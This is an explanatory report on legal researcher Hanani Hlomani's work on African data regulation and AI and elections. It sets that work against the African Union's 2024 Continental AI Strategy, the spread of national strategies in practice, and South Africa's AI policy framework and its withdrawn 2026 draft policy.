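# Hanani Hlomani, data regulation and African AI strategies

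## Who is Hanani Hlomani, and what does the African Union's AI strategy ask of governments?

Hanani Hlomani is a legal researcher in Cape Town who works on data regulation, the rules on who may collect, share, move and reuse data. An undated staff profile, Research ICT Africa's *Hanani Hlomani*, lists him as a research fellow at that institute, which studies digital governance in Africa. He earned his first law degree at the University of Fort Hare and a master's in intellectual property law at the University of Cape Town, where he was working on a doctorate in commercial law when the profile was written. His listed interests include privacy law, financial technology and artificial intelligence. His main paper on data, Hlomani and Ncube's *Data Regulation in Africa* (2023), covers the free flow of data, open data and cyber security. The latest dated source for his post is the author note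 to Timcke and Hlomani's *AI and the Future of Democracy in Africa* (February 2024), so he may have moved since.

Searches found no published assessment by Hlomani of the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which the union's Executive Council endorsed in July 2024. Colleagues at his institute have written about AI policy, but he may not share their views. Any comparison between his arguments and the strategy therefore relies on work that predates it.

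The African Union (AU) is the organisation of Africa's 55 states. In 2019 one of its technical committees, meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh, asked member states to form a working group on AI and consider a common African position. The committee did not approve an outline until November 2023. The Executive Council, made up of representatives of the member states, then told the AU Commission, the union's secretariat, to write a full strategy quickly. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 and finished a draft in May. That draft, the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), acknowledges technical and financial support from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The Council endorsed the final version in Accra on 18–19 July, according to the AU's announcement.

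More than one drafting team worked under the AU's name. *Oarabile Mudongo*, a researcher profile from the Kenyan law centre CIPIT, lists Mudongo as a member of a writing team for a continental AI strategy under the AU's High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies. Mentions of "the AU strategy" from before July 2024 may therefore refer to a different document from the one the Council endorsed.

### Strategy, policy and law

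A strategy states what a government wants and how it plans to get there. A policy is usually more specific. It sets out the government's position, names the bodies that will carry it out, and may announce a bill. Only a law, enacted by a legislature and enforceable by courts, can give a regulator new powers or a citizen a new claim in court. Lawyers call strategies and policies "soft law" and enacted laws "hard law". The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* finds that Africa's AI governance so far includes a good deal of soft law, and treats the European Union's AI Act as the standard example of hard law.

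Governments use the labels loosely. The AU counts Rwanda among six countries with stand-alone AI strategies, though Rwanda calls its document a policy. In South Africa the steps are easier to tell apart. *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* (Timcke, Schroeder and Haller, 2024) describes the country's framework as a first step towards either a national policy or an AI act. By October 2025 Dumisani Sondlo, the official leading the work, had ruled out an act, telling a conference, "We are not going to go for legislation at all with this policy" (Daily Maverick, 2025). The government published a draft policy in April 2026 and withdrew it soon afterwards (DLA Piper, *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The withdrawal did not change anyone's legal rights, because the draft had not created any.

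The AU strategy is also soft law, with no ratification procedure and no penalty for governments that ignore it. By contrast, the Malabo Convention, the AU's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, binds the states that ratify it, and it took nine years to collect the fifteen ratifications it needed. In the foreword to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the commissioner responsible urges countries to "accelerate the domestication of the strategy", or turn it into national measures. The main text leaves the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for that with the member states. At a later G20 summit on AI in Africa, the AU's speaker described the strategy as one that "establishes principles".

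Endorsement still gives the Commission a mandate and a programme of work, and gives national officials an agreed text to cite when they ask their cabinets for funding or legislation. Under the strategy's wording, however, a government that endorses it and does nothing has broken a political commitment but no legal duty. Binding rules would have to come later, from national parliaments or a new AU instrument. The drafters foresee both and want model AI legislation that states can adapt, as well as a regional instrument on data transfers.

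### Five focus areas, fifteen action areas

The strategy's summary lists five focus areas: harnessing the benefits of AI, addressing its risks, building capabilities, cooperating within Africa and abroad, and stimulating investment. The main text lists six because it includes governance and regulation as a separate area. This makes little practical difference, since governance is the first of the fifteen action areas in both versions.

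Eight of those fifteen are about getting more AI built and used. Three of the eight cover adoption in the public sector, in private firms, and in priority fields such as agriculture, health and education. The other five cover start-ups, datasets and computing, skills, research, and investment. Three more of the fifteen concern cooperation, including a larger African role in global AI governance. The last four cover governance, ethical principles, technical standards for safety, and information integrity, which includes disinformation and teaching people to judge what they read. The emphasis on building and using AI follows from the drafters' account of Africa's current position. In 2023 Africa had 1.8% of the world's large data centres, and existing capacity met about a tenth of African demand.

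The drafters set out a sequence for governance. Governments should first enforce and, where necessary, amend their existing laws, including those on data protection, consumer protection, competition and access to information. They should then look for gaps in areas such as protection for gig workers, standards for public purchasing of AI, and approval of AI as a medical device. National AI strategies follow, after open public consultation. Assessment tools and independent review come next, with African-led research throughout. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, treat this layered approach as the foundation for the rest of the strategy. They also point out that some countries have chosen a narrower route. Benin, for example, mostly plans to update existing rules and institutions.

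### Who has to do what

Near the front of the strategy is a "Call for Action" that assigns work by name. The Commission has seven tasks:

- write a five-year implementation plan that allows for the large differences between member states;
- conduct African-led research on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI;
- run policy dialogues among governments and other interested groups;
- bring AI into the AU's development agenda and its partnerships;
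- host an annual conference on AI safety and security, and set up an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security;
- develop new ways of financing AI work;
- draw up an inventory of the continent's AI research centres and think tanks.

The African Union's AI strategy asks member states to do five things: develop national AI strategies and governance mechanisms, build and keep a pool of AI specialists, declare AI a national priority and raise domestic money for it, promote start-ups and young people's digital skills, and develop "innovative and agile" regulation for the safety and security of advanced AI systems.

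These are the firmest requests in the document, in that each specifies who should act. Several of the requests to the Commission are also easy to check because they call for specific things: an implementation plan, a conference, an expert group and an inventory. For governments, the requests for a national strategy and a declaration of AI as a priority are the easiest to check. It is much harder to judge whether a state has done enough to "promote" start-ups.

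The chapters that follow contain dozens of further items under two headings, "High-Level Recommendations" and "Associated Actions". The actions are sometimes more concrete than the recommendations, but some items appear under both headings. The education chapter, for example, lists support for national AI competencies for teachers and students as a recommendation and then, almost word for word, as an action. Most items also don't name who should carry them out. A proposal to "adopt algorithmic or AI transparency registers", public lists of the AI systems in use in each country with a way to complain about them, would be a real change in how African governments use AI. But it doesn't specify which ministry or regulator would keep such a register, or by when. It is safer to read everything outside the Call for Action as advice unless it comes with a date or a responsible body.

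### Timetable, money and monitoring

Few items do come with a date. The main ones are these:

| Period | What the strategy schedules |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Preparatory work |
| 2025–2026 | Phase 1: governance frameworks, national AI strategies, fundraising and training; creation of an AI advisory board and designation of centres of excellence |
| 2027 | Midterm review |
| From 2028 | Phase 2: core projects, based on the review |
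| 2025–2030 | Two forums on financing responsible AI |
| 2030 | Target year for the strategic objectives |

Neither phase includes 2027. If the timetable holds, most of the large projects will start two or three years before the target date.

The strategy has no budget, no estimate of what its fifteen action areas would cost, and no required contribution from any state. Its chapters differ on where the money should come from. The chapter on investment says AI development in Africa should rely mainly on African governments and firms, so that the continent controls its own capabilities, but the same paragraph calls African private finance for AI "insignificant". The chapter on partnerships covers funding from foreign governments, development funds, philanthropies and global technology companies, and proposes a regional fund for responsible AI that would draw on several of them. These positions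 are compatible if domestic money eventually replaces outside money, but the strategy has no plan for that transition and leaves it to a financing strategy that has not been written.

The plans for monitoring are more structured. The AU intends to build an African AI readiness index, a web dashboard and a portal for tracking progress, and to work with regional AI observatories that collect data. Member states would evaluate their own national strategies and supply information on budgets, funding and targets. The weakness is that the continental strategy has hardly any numerical targets of its own, so the index would have to set the standard for progress as well as measure it. One stated purpose of the 2027 review is to refine the indicators. In May 2026, both the index and the review were still listed as planned.

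### Safety, rights and impact assessment

The drafters define safe and secure AI mostly in terms of information security, which means keeping unauthorised people out of systems, preventing data leaks, and promptly finding, fixing and containing breaches. The threats they list are broader than this definition and include fraud, cyber-attacks, sexual abuse images, illegal surveillance, synthetic media that erode trust in government, and physical danger once generative AI becomes part of critical infrastructure or weapons. They also describe how military AI could cause escalation if a system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side raises its readiness, and the other responds in kind.

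The actions are modest compared with the threats. They are the expert group and the annual conference, a centre of excellence to analyse risks, awareness-raising, and a review of national cybersecurity. The eleventh action area includes technical standards for safety and security, but no action in the safety chapter would produce one. The closest is a general line about "practical tools and standards" in the governance chapter. The document does not require advanced models to pass a test before release or set a level of capability at which extra duties begin.

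The governance chapter's proposal for an independent regional AI Ethics Board goes further. The board would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant potential effects on African societies. Taken literally, this means review before development, which few governments had attempted in 2024. But the text doesn't give the board the power to refuse an application, or give a laboratory in California or Hangzhou a reason to submit one. The strategy also calls for the Commission to lead African participation in global debates on the "existential risks of AI", but takes no position on those risks.

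Human rights have a firmer basis outside the strategy. Under the strategy's guiding principles, AI in Africa must "always uphold human dignity" and respect the rights in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Charter is a treaty, so governments that are party to it already owe those duties whether or not they have an AI strategy. The AU adds a proposal for independent national institutions that oversee AI, enforce standards and offer redress for violations. It recommends supporting states in creating these institutions but doesn't set minimum powers for them.

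The African Union's strategy sets no rules for some contested uses of AI. It lists unlawful surveillance among the dangers to democracy, but it also recommends AI for policing and crime prevention, with no specific conditions for facial recognition. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the African Charter, called on states to keep AI under human control and to codify that as a human rights principle. The strategy describes this resolution but includes no equivalent in its own list of actions.

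Impact assessments examine whom an AI system may harm and how. The AU endorses them as good practice, with UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment as the model, and suggests consulting the communities affected. The chapter on gender and inclusion recommends assessments before and after a system is introduced, to find and reduce harm to women and other groups at risk. Making assessments mandatory would take a national law, which would have to settle which systems need one, who pays for it, whether the public can read it, and what happens if the result is bad. The strategy does not address these questions.

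### Data protection

Data is the part of the strategy closest to Hlomani's own field, and the part that relies most on earlier AU texts. The drafters want to protect personal data while greatly increasing the supply of open, good-quality African data for training AI. They refer governments to the AU Data Policy Framework, the union's 2022 guidance on governing data, for how to balance these aims. They recommend national laws on personal data, standards for sharing data securely, and systems designed with privacy protections from the start. Akana and King'ori note that some African data protection laws already restrict automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people, and that regulators in Senegal and Morocco have used existing powers to act against facial recognition. In those countries, part of what the strategy recommends was enforceable law before the AU endorsed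 the strategy.

The African Union's strategy encourages member states to share data with one another, proposes regional data pools, and calls for a regional instrument on cross-border data transfers in line with the Malabo Convention and the Data Policy Framework. National data policies should also "address issues of localisation", meaning rules that keep certain data inside a country. The strategy leaves governments to decide how far they can take such rules before they defeat the purpose of the regional pools.

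## Which of Hlomani's published arguments bear on AI strategies?

Hlomani addresses AI strategies most directly in a Daily Maverick opinion piece, *Why South Africa needs a more holistic and contextual approach to AI*. The piece is undated, but he wrote it a few months before the EU was due to adopt its AI Act, which places it in 2023 or early 2024. His other relevant works are the paper on data regulation, written with Caroline Ncube, also of the University of Cape Town, and a report on AI and elections, written with Scott Timcke, a colleague at Research ICT Africa.

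### Strategy first, then law

South Africa had no national AI strategy when Hlomani wrote, and he wanted one as the first step towards regulation. He considered the EU's forthcoming AI Act, which would sort AI systems by risk, ban a few uses and put heavy duties on high-risk systems. He also considered a UK government white paper that gave more weight to innovation. He thought neither model would transfer easily, because both assume that everyone involved has the same information and can judge the risks accurately, and "in South Africa, this is far from the truth". He also thought detailed rules fail with tools like ChatGPT, which have no fixed purpose, because users can still find a way to harmful uses that the makers have ruled out. The EU met part of that objection by adding separate duties for general-purpose models before it adopted the Act.

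He calls his alternative a "contextual, holistic approach", a vague label for a fairly specific set of steps. The government would adopt a strategy that treats AI as a tool for development, addresses the risks of bias, discrimination and large job losses, and includes guidelines on fairness, security, accountability and transparency. An advisory council from government, business, civil society and universities would take part. Hlomani suggested that either the existing Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution or a "smaller, nimbler" council do the drafting, though he credited the commission with only one key contribution so far. The government would then need a framework act that sets out principles and standards and lets a minister or a digital regulator write new rules quickly as the technology changes. He wanted enforcement to be independent and transparent.

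Hlomani wanted the act to combine the prescriptive and risk-based approaches, which is in some tension with his claim shortly before that the prescriptive one is useless for generative AI. The two positions might be reconciled if a regulator could make rules quickly, since detailed rules do less harm when the regulator can replace them in weeks. But he does not discuss that this would also move power from parliament to officials, or that the shortage of information he sees in South Africa would affect those officials too.

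Hlomani's sequence starts with the strategy, while the AU's starts with existing laws. He has not compared the two. The AU's order could protect people sooner, while his would give lawmakers a clearer idea of what a new act is for.

He also wanted the act to settle whether an AI system can count as an author or inventor, a question he had worked on with the lawyer Andrew Rens. In slides on copyright, Rens and Hlomani call AI "the next general purpose technology" and trace the path from input data through a model to its output. The input stage matters most for a national strategy because copyright can stop a developer from training on a text or image even when it contains no personal data.

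### The case for letting data move

Hlomani and Ncube's paper bears on AI strategies because AI developers need large datasets, and the rules it covers determine which ones they can lawfully assemble. Hlomani and Ncube mention AI only in passing, mostly as a source of data. They were writing in October 2021, sixteen months before publication and almost three years before the AU endorsed its AI strategy.

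Hlomani and Ncube distinguish personal data, which relates to an identifiable person, from non-personal data, such as weather records, share prices or personal records with everything that identifies people removed. By their count, about 24 of Africa's 55 countries had some law on personal data. They think governments have concentrated on personal data and neglected the rest. A country with no separate rules for non-personal data may end up applying the stricter rules for personal data to all of it.

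The line between personal and anonymous data is hard to draw. In the *Breyer* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that information can be personal even if the holder needs extra details from someone else to identify the person. A dataset that looks anonymous today may therefore become personal once another dataset can be matched with it.

Hlomani and Ncube want both kinds of data to move freely between African countries, with safeguards. A small firm could then sell online in several countries without building a separate storage system in each, and a large one could run its operations from one place. Governments could deliver services more cheaply, and workers could take jobs abroad without leaving home. Data localisation makes firms pay for storage and processing capacity they would not otherwise need, which hurts start-ups most.

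The reasoning is plausible, but the figures behind it are mostly global or European. One is an estimate that real-time traffic navigation could save up to 730 million hours and €20 billion in labour costs. Hlomani and Ncube give no figure for what localisation has cost an African economy. Their closest evidence is a 2017 case in which Rwanda's telecoms regulator fined the operator MTN US$8.5 million for keeping Rwandan customers' data in Uganda and running its IT services abroad, in breach of its licence. They suggest that such fines may put off investors, but do not show that this one did.

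### Open data and shared formats

Hlomani and Ncube pair the free movement of data with open data, especially from public bodies, and with open standards, which are shared rules for publishing it, because moving data freely does little good if nobody can read it. Their example is the General Transit Feed Specification, a format developed by Google in which transport agencies publish their routes and timetables. Because the format is the same everywhere, any developer can build a trip planner from the data. They argue that shared formats also weaken market leaders who rely on proprietary ones, and that governments too often tell organisations what to publish without telling them how.

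Much of this part relies on guidance from the Open Data Institute, which promotes open data, and it conflates standardising data with publishing it. A hospital can keep its records in a standard format and never publish them. One benefit they list is that standards make it easy to link different datasets, but this also makes it easier to identify people in an anonymous one. They do not connect this risk with their own discussion of *Breyer*, though a government that opened its health or welfare data for AI training would have to.

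### Lessons from the European Union

Hlomani and Ncube use the EU as their benchmark. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets personal data move within the EU subject to safeguards. A 2018 regulation lets organisations store and process non-personal data anywhere in the EU, and public authorities keep their access to it even when it is in another member state. Hlomani and Ncube conclude that data has little value unless it moves, and that personal and non-personal data need different rules. They also prefer several narrow laws under one strategy to a single large law, because a legislature can amend one without disturbing the others, and this reasoning applies to AI as well.

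Their evidence that the European approach works is thin. They acknowledge that its effects are still unfolding, and point to the number of countries that have borrowed from it, which shows influence more than results. The EU also has powers that the AU lacks, since its regulations bind member states directly and its court can enforce them. In their own survey, for example, the Economic Community of Central African States had adopted a model data protection law in 2016 but could not bind its members, and only three of the ten had passed a national privacy law. In his later article on South Africa, Hlomani was warier of copying Europe, at least on AI.

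### National rules and the Malabo Convention

Hlomani and Ncube survey nine countries under the heading of data localisation. The rules, as they stood in late 2021, vary a great deal:

| Country | Rule or proposal |
|---|---|
| Rwanda | Critical government data must be in the national data centre |
| Nigeria | Domestic card payments must go through a local switch |
| Ghana | A 2018 draft would have sent all domestic payments through a state-owned system |
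| Senegal | The president announced that all government data would move to a new state data centre |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Firms need approval before processing personal data outside the West African bloc ECOWAS |
| Egypt | Sending personal data abroad needs a permit and adequate protection at the other end |
| Angola | Firms must notify the data protection authority before sending personal data abroad |
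| Kenya | Sending sensitive data abroad needs explicit consent and proof of equal protection |
| South Africa | Sending personal data abroad needs a legal ground, such as consent or adequate protection |

The first four keep, or would have kept, certain data in the country. The other five let data leave on conditions, as the GDPR does for exports from the EU. Hlomani and Ncube concede that South Africa's act is not explicitly a localisation law but worry that officials could apply it as one. Their concern is fair, but it makes localisation look more common than it was. Côte d'Ivoire's rule even resembles the European model, with easier movement inside a regional bloc and controls on data leaving it.

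Hlomani and Ncube place the Malabo Convention above the national laws. States that join must apply six principles to personal data, including consent, accuracy and confidentiality, and give people the right to see and correct their data and to object to its use. Health records count as sensitive and get extra protection. The cybersecurity chapter requires states to adopt national strategies, set up monitoring bodies and criminalise attacks on computer systems. Hlomani and Ncube value the convention as the only binding African instrument to cover both privacy and security. They also point out that it never defines cybersecurity and does little for non-personal data.

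The convention entered into force in June 2023, four months after the paper came out, but neither Kenya nor South Africa was among the first fifteen states to ratify it. The AU Data Policy Framework was still a draft in October 2021, so the paper does not assess it.

Hlomani and Ncube had higher hopes for trade talks. They saw the e-commerce negotiations under the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), the AU's project for a single market, as a chance to agree on common principles for data. *The AfCFTA Digital Protocol* (Kugler, 2024) reports that member states adopted a protocol on digital trade in February 2024 while still negotiating an annex on cross-border data transfers. AU heads of state adopted that annex on 16 February 2025, according to the law firm AB & David. The African Union's *Protocol to the AfCFTA Agreement on Digital Trade* defines personal data and open government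 information separately, so it addresses some of what Hlomani and Ncube thought African law had neglected.

Formal agreement has not removed the risk of conflicting rules. In November 2024, participants at the African School of Internet Governance (AfriSIG) stressed the need to align the protocol with the Data Policy Framework.

### An illustration: pooling health records

Suppose a hospital group in Kenya and another in South Africa want to pool chest X-rays to train an AI system that detects tuberculosis. This example uses the transfer rules as Hlomani and Ncube described them, which may have changed since.

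If the training takes place in Cape Town, the Kenyan scans have to cross the border. The Kenyan group needs explicit consent from its patients, and people who had an X-ray years ago probably never gave it. It also has to prove that the scans will be as well protected in South Africa as at home. Draft regulations from 2021 would also have required a copy to stay in Kenya if the processing served a public good. If the training takes place in Nairobi, the South African group has more options, because it can rely on either consent or the recipient's duty to protect the data. The law may therefore lead the project to choose Nairobi even if the better computers are in Cape Town.

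The groups could try to avoid the problem by making the scans anonymous. Removing names and patient numbers is easy, but a rare condition, an age and a district may still identify someone if matched with another register. Removing ages and districts as well would make the data safer but less useful, because developers could no longer check whether the system works equally well for children or in rural areas.

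Several of the paper's proposals would help here. Hlomani and Ncube want countries to align their data protection rules and sign agreements to protect each other's data and investigate breaches across borders. A shared format would let the developers combine the two sets of files without months of conversion. They also propose "data specificity", meaning that each country states which kinds of data may and may not leave. Both governments could then list properly anonymised scans as free to move.

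They do not discuss another option, federated learning, in which developers train the model inside each country and send only its numerical settings across the border. This would satisfy many localisation rules, but it needs adequate computers in both countries, and a model's settings can sometimes reveal details of the records used to train it.

### The case for keeping data at home

Governments often defend localisation on grounds of security, and Hlomani and Ncube answer this argument most fully. They call it a fallacy that data is safer because of where it is stored. Strong encryption and good physical and digital controls protect data, and large cloud companies can usually afford better ones than a small ministry can. This is convincing up to a point, but they cite no study for their claim that open data policies have produced better security. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that moving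 data brings considerable security risks. The two statements are compatible only if the gain from better-run data centres outweighs the added exposure, and Hlomani and Ncube do not try to measure either.

A better argument for localisation is that it gives a country more control over data. A court can order a company to hand over or delete data on a server in its own country, but it may have no practical way to enforce the order abroad. A foreign government may also be able to demand data from a company under its jurisdiction, however good the encryption is, if the company holds the keys. Hlomani and Ncube partly answer this by proposing agreements between countries on investigating breaches. These could work between Kenya and South Africa, but they would help much less with data held by an American or Chinese firm unless its home government also signed.

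Localisation can also serve as industrial policy. Egypt's communications minister linked the country's data protection law to efforts to build a local data centre industry, and Senegal's president spoke of digital sovereignty. Hlomani and Ncube accept that each state may make its own laws, and data specificity leaves room for exceptions, but they do not ask whether building local capacity might justify the extra cost. Local options have improved since they wrote. JURIST's *AI Sovereignty in South Africa* (2026) reports that the technology group Altron announced the country's first operational "AI factory", a computing centre for training and running AI models, in October 2025. It runs on hardware and software from the American company NVIDIA, so keeping data there would reduce but not end dependence on foreign suppliers.

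### Elections and outside control of AI

Hlomani's work with Timcke strengthens the case about control. Their report came out in February 2024, although the suggested citation in Research ICT Africa's summary of it, *decoding the ballot*, is dated February 2023. In their article on the report, Timcke and Hlomani write that AI was "not yet a primary threat" to the integrity of democratic processes but could soon become one if left unchecked. They based this partly on earlier technologies, and expected AI to rearrange existing political structures more than overturn them. Online popularity does not always turn into votes, as Kenyans acknowledge in the slogan "Vitu Kwa Ground", roughly "things are different on the ground". Timcke and Hlomani also worried that richer parties could buy better tools for targeting voters, and that governments could use facial recognition against opponents, which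 they said was already happening in Uganda.

Okolo's *African Democracy in the Era of Generative Disinformation* (2024) cites Timcke and Hlomani's report for the concern that AI-made disinformation could worsen existing problems around African elections. Okolo describes an audio clip, released hours before Nigeria's 2023 presidential vote, in which a candidate supposedly planned to rig the result, and at least four uses of generative AI in South Africa's 2024 campaign. Okolo writes that such material has influenced election results, but these examples show only that it was used. They are consistent with Timcke and Hlomani's "not yet", though that judgment is almost three years old and concerned much weaker AI systems.

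Their recommendations are closer to the content of an AI strategy than anything in the data paper. They want independent election bodies and civil society groups to be able to audit algorithms and examine the data behind them. They also want governments to update their laws and coordinate rules across Africa. Research ICT Africa's summary of the report calls the AU Data Policy Framework "a good starting point" for data governance. That one line in a summary of joint work is the closest thing to a published view of the framework from Hlomani.

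Timcke and Hlomani also argue that companies and governments outside Africa largely shape how AI arrives there, often with little regard for African needs, and that Africans should contest this. That argument is hard to reconcile with the data paper's support for free movement "across the continent and across the globe". If most of the firms able to train large models are foreign, a government that lets its data leave freely may mainly be supplying those firms. Hlomani has not addressed the conflict in print. Data specificity could allow a government to let data move freely within Africa but attach conditions when it leaves the continent, such as payment, access to the resulting model or a right to audit it.

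## How have African AI strategies fared in practice, and what happened in South Africa?

By April 2026, 17 African countries, just under a third of the AU's 55 members, had adopted a national AI strategy, according to a table in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*. The total is approximate because the table lists Zimbabwe twice and lists Lesotho as both having a strategy and still developing one. South Africa appears only among the countries still developing one, with Togo and Uganda. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, drew partly on a workshop in Nairobi with officials and experts from 12 African countries.

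Mauritius adopted the first African AI strategy in 2018. Kenya, Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Libya adopted theirs in 2025, after the African Union (AU) had asked every member state for one. The request may have encouraged them, but eight countries had already adopted strategies by the end of 2023, before the AU had its own.

### Budgets, laws and institutions

The evidence on funding is the most limited. The OECD gives no figure for what any African government has budgeted or spent on its strategy. It describes tight public finances, falling foreign aid and competition from more urgent needs, and says many AI projects lack the stable funding to continue past the pilot phase. Some projects exist, such as a supercomputer in Senegal, a coding scheme in Ghana that aims to reach a million people, and a nationwide AI curriculum in Kenya, but the OECD does not show that a strategy led to any of them.

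It gives fewer examples of AI governance: a national framework in Egypt and ethics guidelines in Rwanda. The examples are only a selection, but they fit what *Beyond Uniformity* (Obia, 2026) found in the 14 African strategies publicly available at the time. Policymakers gave most attention to developing AI, then to its benefits, and least to controlling it.

Few African governments have moved from AI strategies to legislation. In *Strategy as Governance*, Yilma and Wodajo (2025) found only two with AI bills under way in late 2025, Morocco and Ethiopia. Morocco had no AI strategy. Ethiopia's draft resembles the EU's AI Act and includes criminal penalties.

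Older types of law are more widespread. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) counts 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with cybersecurity or cybercrime laws. In 2021, Hlomani and Ncube counted about 24 with some law on personal data, though the two counts may use different definitions.

New institutions mostly promote AI, and some also regulate it. Ethiopia's AI Institute does research, develops and sells AI products, drafts policy and legislation, helps the police with AI-related crime, and regulates private AI research. It could therefore end up regulating its own competitors. Segun and colleagues report that the AU has appointed an advisory group on AI, peace and security, which was one of the specific tasks in its strategy.

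The OECD found that most countries were still working out which body was in charge, how ministries should coordinate and how to track progress. The AU's readiness index was still being planned in May 2026, so there was no common official measure for comparing countries.

### The 26.8% figure

On AI safety, Segun and colleagues write that only 26.8% of the African states measured (11 of 41) "showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability". The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, an unofficial survey of 138 countries that several of the paper's authors helped produce.

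The index researchers looked for evidence from November 2021 to November 2023 of government frameworks, government actions, and work by non-state actors. A country counted among the 11 if they found evidence of at least one of these. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three. Its framework evidence was a passage in a digital masterplan calling for a future AI plan that would make systems safe.

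A country could meet this low standard through the work of a university or campaign group, even if its government had not tested a single AI system or issued a single rule. The 26.8% figure is therefore probably too high as a measure of what governments were doing in that period.

The figure is useful as a baseline from 2023, but its data predate the AU strategy, South Africa's framework and the strategies that Kenya and Nigeria adopted in 2025. The survey left out 14 AU members, and in the 30 countries where researchers found nothing, some work may have left no public record. The index also doesn't measure whether any of this activity made an AI system safer.

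A lack of equipment may partly explain the low score. Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and Segun and colleagues say this makes it hard for African groups to run the large automated tests that safety institutes elsewhere run on the most advanced models. They propose an African AI Safety Institute and a set of tests in more than 25 African languages. Timcke co-wrote the paper, which cites his elections report with Hlomani when discussing the problem of using a chatbot with mainly American values in other cultures.

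### Is a strategy worth having before the means exist?

Yilma and Wodajo think a strategy is worth little unless laws and institutions follow. Without these, they argue, African policymakers "would be settling for less" than their counterparts elsewhere. They point to the EU, which hinted at new legislation in its 2018 AI strategy and passed the AI Act six years later. They see no such path in the AU strategy, which doesn't make clear whether governments should pass laws or only write their own strategies.

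Yilma and Wodajo argue that the AU wrote the strategy mainly for use abroad. When the AU's Executive Council endorsed it in July 2024, the UN was negotiating its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission, told the Council that the strategy and a companion document would serve as "advocacy instruments" for the African position. Yilma and Wodajo doubt that the strategy achieved much even at the UN, because the compact's main results on AI were a scientific panel and a regular dialogue.

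The speech is good evidence of why the AU was in a hurry, but governments can still act on the strategy's calls for national strategies and model legislation, whatever the original motive was. Yilma and Wodajo's worry about imitation is harder to answer. The AU strategy cites the EU, Canada and the United Kingdom as examples for governments, although Canada had not passed its AI bill and the UK had no AI law to copy.

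In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) is more sympathetic to acting early. He studied 99 AU policy documents and statements from 2017 to 2024, most of them about digital policy in general. In them, the AU openly admits weaknesses, including that about 590 million Africans have no electricity and nearly 300 million live more than 50 kilometres from a fibre or cable connection. In his reading, the AU treats these gaps as a reason to act, publishes plans to attract money, build institutions and commit governments to a direction, and "uses vision to provoke capacity into being".

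This approach makes sense, because a government that waited for universal electricity before planning for AI would leave foreign suppliers to make most of the decisions in the meantime. But Turobov also warns that plans can become too detached from the institutions needed to carry them out, and he names the AU strategy's targets for 2025 as the decisive test. His evidence is about what the AU says, so it cannot show whether the method works.

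The two accounts broadly agree on the goal but disagree about how much credit a strategy deserves before a country reaches it. If Turobov's more hopeful reading is right, budgets, staff and enforceable rules should start to appear within a few years of a strategy's adoption. So far the evidence favours Yilma and Wodajo, since the number of strategies has grown but there are almost no AI laws and public figures on spending are hard to find. South Africa fits neither account easily, because it has more regulators, universities and data centres than most African countries but still has no finished policy.

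### South Africa's 2024 framework

South Africa's communications department released a discussion document in April 2024 and the AI policy framework in August, according to ITWeb, a South African technology news site. The framework drew 32 submissions.

Timcke, Zara Schroeder and Drew Haller of Research ICT Africa published a critique of the framework in November 2024. Hlomani was not a co-author. Timcke and colleagues liked the framework's commitment to evidence and public benefit, but found that it rarely assigned responsibility to anyone. It proposed a platform to guide the work without specifying its members or how they would make decisions, and budgets were already strained.

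They also thought it neglected economics. Expanding internet coverage does little for people who cannot afford to use it, and a few firms with better access to data could dominate the market. Companies in the United States, Europe and China control most of the hardware, so Timcke and colleagues wanted South Africa to use trade agreements to secure long-term access to it. They also warned that the country could train AI specialists and then lose them to employers abroad.

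### The draft policy of April 2026

The full draft answered the complaint about responsibility with a large number of new bodies. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April, ran to 86 pages and gave the public until 10 June to comment. It proposed seven new institutions:

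| Proposed body | Main job |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission or Office | Coordinate policy and track progress |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical standards, including on bias and privacy |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Audit and certify AI systems and assess their effects on human rights |
| AI Ombudsperson | Let people challenge AI-driven decisions and obtain redress |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people harmed by AI when liability is hard to establish |
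| National AI Safety Institute | Advance safety research and write guidelines with similar bodies abroad |
| AI-powered monitoring centre | Track the efficiency of public services |

The design was unfinished. The ethics board was supposed to enforce rules but might have been a non-profit company. The regulator was an "Authority" in one passage and a "Council" in another. A separate forum would have coordinated the existing regulators for telecoms, privacy, competition and finance. The superfund was modelled on the Road Accident Fund, which gets its money from a fuel levy. DLA Piper asked who would pay for the AI version, how officials would calculate compensation, and who would count as an affected person.

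On safety, the department borrowed the EU's method of sorting systems by risk. It wanted mandatory testing of high-stakes systems, regular planning for possible disasters, and legal remedies against deepfakes. It also went further than the AU strategy by accepting that some highly capable general-purpose models "present unpredictable risks" and need different regulatory thresholds, though it left those thresholds to later work.

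The proposals on rights were the most developed. People affected by an automated decision would receive a plain-language notice and have a way to contest it. Every organisation using AI would name an official or body accountable for the system. High-risk and public-sector systems would have to be open to audit, and the results would be published. If a law made these duties enforceable, they would help someone refused a grant or loan by an automated system more than a general commitment to fairness would.

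The sections on data, the subject closest to Hlomani's work, contradict themselves. The department wanted strict enforcement of the Protection of Personal Information Act, the country's data protection law. Elsewhere it called for treating non-private, unregulated data as a public good, but in the next sentence it wrote that local personal data "must be treated as a public good" as well. This could be careless drafting, but a health department could read it as permission to share patient records.

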